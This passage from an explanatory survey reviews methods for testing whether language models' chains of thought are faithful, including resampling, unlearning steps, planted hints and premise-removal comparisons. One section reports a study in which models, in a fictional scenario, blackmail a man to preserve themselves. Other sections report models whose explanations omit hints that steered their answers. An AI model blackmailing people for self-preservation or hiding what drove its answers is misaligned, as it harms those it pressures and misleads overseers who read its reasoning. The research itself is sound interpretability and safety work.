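Here *p*(*a*) is the share of continuations that end in answer *a* when the sentence is replaced, and *q*(*a*) is the share when it is kept. Suppose a model answers "19" in 80% of continuations when the sentence is kept and in 40% when it is replaced, and otherwise answers "20". The importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

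Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They picked ten hard math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and examined one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work affected the answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. In the forced-answer test, by contrast, calculations had appeared to matter most.

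In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first pointed to 20. Its thirteenth sentence introduced a different plan, converting the number to decimal. This gave 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits, and the model later identified the error in its first method, which had counted a leading zero. Resampling shows a large jump in accuracy at the thirteenth sentence. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show the jump, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

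Restated steps are also a problem for resampling, because a model that doesn't write a sentence at one point may write it a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the chain. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measure the sentence's importance only in continuations where the content never returns.

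They tried this on a fictional scenario in which a model can protect itself by blackmailing a man over an affair. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. The simpler importance measure gave similar scores to every type of sentence. The measure that required the removed content to stay absent gave higher scores to sentences that planned the blackmail, while statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect. The statements about survival were also the easiest to remove, taking between one and four attempts. Yet someone reading the chain would probably have thought self-preservation was the motive.

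The result for plans needs some caution, because if no plan for blackmail appears anywhere in a continuation, the model has probably already gone in another direction, perhaps for an unrelated reason. The missing plan may then be a result of that change rather than its cause. This doesn't affect the low score for self-preservation, because the models usually blackmailed Kyle even without sentences about it.

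Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the chains. Sentences written by hand or copied from other chains had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Resampled sentences, which the model itself generated in context, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same reasoning in another style, which may explain the difference. A test that edits a chain by hand may therefore underestimate how much the chain matters.

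Resampling fills the gap that deletion leaves, and repeated resampling handles steps that reappear. Neither solves redundancy in general, and Bogdan and colleagues list overdetermined answers among their method's limits. If a model always reaches the same answer, both groups of continuations have the same mix of answers, so every sentence scores zero. A model that always judges "Bob is green" correctly would therefore get an importance of zero for each step of its chain, however it reached the answer.

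### Erasing a step from the model's memory

Deleting a fact from a chain doesn't delete it from the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such facts from the weights. They had a model write a chain for a multiple-choice question, then, separately for each step, trained the model to make that step less probable. They applied this training only to the step's content words, so that the model would lose the information but keep its ability to write sentences. They then asked the question again without letting the model write a chain. If its answer had changed, they counted the original chain as faithful.

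They used four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of up to 250 questions each. For comparison, they ran another of the 2023 tests by Lanham and colleagues, in which a second model inserts a mistake into one step of the chain. The table shows how often the answer changed on two of the question sets, which cover school science and general knowledge.

| Model | Science: step erased | Science: mistake added | General: step erased | General: mistake added |
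|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 40% | 16% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 64% | 31% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral (7B) | 40% | 32% | 48% | 30% |
| Phi-3 mini | 39% | 28% | 22% | 50% |

Erasure usually changed more answers than adding a mistake did. Tutek and colleagues infer that tests that edit a chain's text may underestimate how faithful the chain is, because a model can fill a gap in the text from memory. They regard their own figures as a lower bound. An unchanged answer may mean that the chain was unfaithful, that the erasure failed, or that the model had another valid route to the answer.

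The figures could also be too high, since retraining may disturb answers that have nothing to do with the erased step. Tutek and colleagues checked this with 20 unrelated questions from each set. Erasing a step left 99.5% of the unrelated answers unchanged for Phi-3 on the science questions, and 95.7% for Llama 3 on the general questions. The chains had about five steps each, and one changed answer was enough to count a chain as faithful. If the five erasures disturb answers independently, about 2.5% of Phi-3's chains would pass by accident, compared with the 39% that passed in total. For Llama 3 on the general questions, about 20% would pass by accident, and only 31% passed in total. Some of the supposedly unrelated questions drew on the same knowledge as the erased step, so these estimates of accidental passes are probably too high.

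There is better evidence that the erasures affected the model's reasoning. When the models wrote new chains after an erasure had changed their answer, those chains supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. However, human ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of erasing it.

Erasure can't replace a removal test on a rule puzzle, because it removes facts from the model's weights, and a fact such as "Bob is big" is only in the prompt. Erasure also measures what the model needs to answer without a chain. To connect this with the chain, Tutek and colleagues kept only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without one. This link assumes that the model reached the answer in the same way both times. The method can't be used on problems that a model can solve only by writing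 out the steps.

### Cues that the chain doesn't mention

Every test so far starts from what the chain contains. To find an influence that the chain omits, a tester has to know about it in advance, and the simplest way to ensure that is to introduce it deliberately.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, did this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They added a remark to each question in which the user favors a randomly chosen answer. For example, one question asks whether the sentence "Zack Greinke struck out" is plausible, and the added remark favors "implausible". They asked each question with and without the remark and kept the cases where the remark moved the model to the suggested answer. This left 100 cases for Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and 86 for Gemma 4 (12 billion).

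Deleting the remark flips the answer, so this is a removal test with a known result. A second model judged whether each explanation gave the remark as a reason. After a correction for answers that flip by chance, Qwen's explanations cited the remark in 22.5% of cases and Gemma's in 12%. When the researchers told the models to ignore the user's opinion, these rates fell to about 2% and 0%. The instruction may have discouraged the models from mentioning the remark even when it still affected their answers.

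A person who read only these chains would miss the cause of most of the changed answers. The chains may still have helped produce those answers. Macar and colleagues tested this with 40 exam questions and a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked chains that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the professor, and copied the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The model then continued from there 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

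So the hint worked partly through the chain, by influencing many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Such a chain contributes to the answer, and each of its sentences may even be necessary, but it doesn't mention the input sentence that steered it.

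### Comparing cited premises with removal

Planted hints test one sentence of the input. A fuller comparison would check, for each piece of information in the input, whether it appears in the model's explanation as a reason for the answer and whether changing it changes the answer. Matton and colleagues developed a method for this in 2025, and Luo and colleagues reprint one of their examples.

In that example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, who had different strengths. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the other applicant, who was now the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited the applicants' skills in about 85% of trials and their ages in more than 60%, but never their gender.

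The method gives each piece of information two numbers. One is how far the mix of answers shifts when the tester changes that piece. The other is how often the explanations credit it. The correlation between the two, *r*, would be 1 if the explanations credited each piece in proportion to its effect. Luo and colleagues calculated *r* for the questions with planted remarks and for 100 questions from BBQ, a set designed to reveal social biases. They also calculated it after a procedure they call the removal wrapper:

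1. The model answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and finds those that the explanation doesn't credit.
3. The second model deletes those pieces from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question without seeing the original, and the user receives only this answer and its explanation.

| Questions | Model | *r* for ordinary answers | *r* with the wrapper |
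|---|---|---|---|
| Planted remarks | Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.274 | 0.873 |
| Planted remarks | Gemma 4 (12B) | 0.335 | 0.924 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5 (9B) | 0.780 | 0.786 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| BBQ | Gemma 4 (12B) | 0.622 | 0.819 |

The low values for planted remarks aren't typical, because Luo and colleagues kept only questions where the remark had changed the answer. The BBQ values are more representative and quite high, so explanations and removal-style tests often agree about what mattered. They don't always agree, however. For the larger Qwen model, the explanations greatly understated the effect of 12 pieces of information and greatly overstated the effect of 25.

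The wrapper reduced the number of overlooked pieces from 12 to 6. The improvement on BBQ is uncertain because the error ranges overlap for every model. With the smaller Qwen model, the number didn't fall, because the model attributed its answer to different information each time it answered, and the wrapper therefore deleted different information.

The wrapper makes the answer fit the explanation. A tester could also use it to investigate what the original answer depended on, by comparing the answers before and after the uncredited sentences are removed. If the answer changes, at least one of those sentences mattered, alone or in combination with others. If it stays the same, the model may still have used them. Suppose a theory states "Bob is rough" and also contains two other sentences from which this fact can be derived. The model looks up the stated fact, but its chain gives the derivation.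 The wrapper would delete the stated fact, the model would derive the same answer from the other two sentences, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that the original chain was unfaithful.

Rules with negation cause a different problem. In the puzzle about Erin, the proof that she is kind leaves out "Erin is round", although the answer depends on it. The wrapper would delete that sentence, which would change the correct answer from true to false. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, deleting one piece of information can change what the rest means.

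Nobody seems to have run this comparison on rule puzzles with today's reasoning models, although the known proofs would make the disagreements much easier to interpret:

| | Deletion flips the answer | Deletion doesn't flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chain cites the sentence | The chain and the test agree that it mattered | The theory has another proof, the model failed to notice the gap, or the citation is unfaithful |
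| The chain doesn't cite the sentence | The chain left out an influence, or the sentence blocks a rule | Neither gives a reason to think it mattered |

A tester can't tell the explanations within a cell apart for a film review or a job application, but for a rule puzzle, a program can check whether the theory has another proof and whether the sentence blocks a rule. The cases that neither check explains would show how often chains misstate which premises the model used. The most informative cases would be those in theories without negation where removing an uncited sentence changes the answer, because a sound reasoner's chain would have to cite every such sentence.

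When deleting a cited sentence changes nothing, evidence from inside the model could help show whether the model used it. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence of its chain at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the words in each later sentence changed. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but only weakly (the average correlation was 0.20). Bogdan and colleagues also warn that blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state. Researchers could apply the same technique to the sentences of a theory, to see whether the step "so Bob is rough" depends on the premises it cites or on the sentence that already states the conclusion.

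Asking a model which sentences mattered is unlikely to settle which ones it used. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues gave nine models finished proofs and asked them to pick out the key steps. Two graduate students chose steps from all parts of the proofs, but most of the models strongly favored steps close to the conclusion. The models had not written these proofs, but a model may well show the same bias when it summarizes its own reasoning. It would then leave out the premises furthest from the conclusion of a long proof, and deleting those premises is an easy way to check whether the model relied on them.
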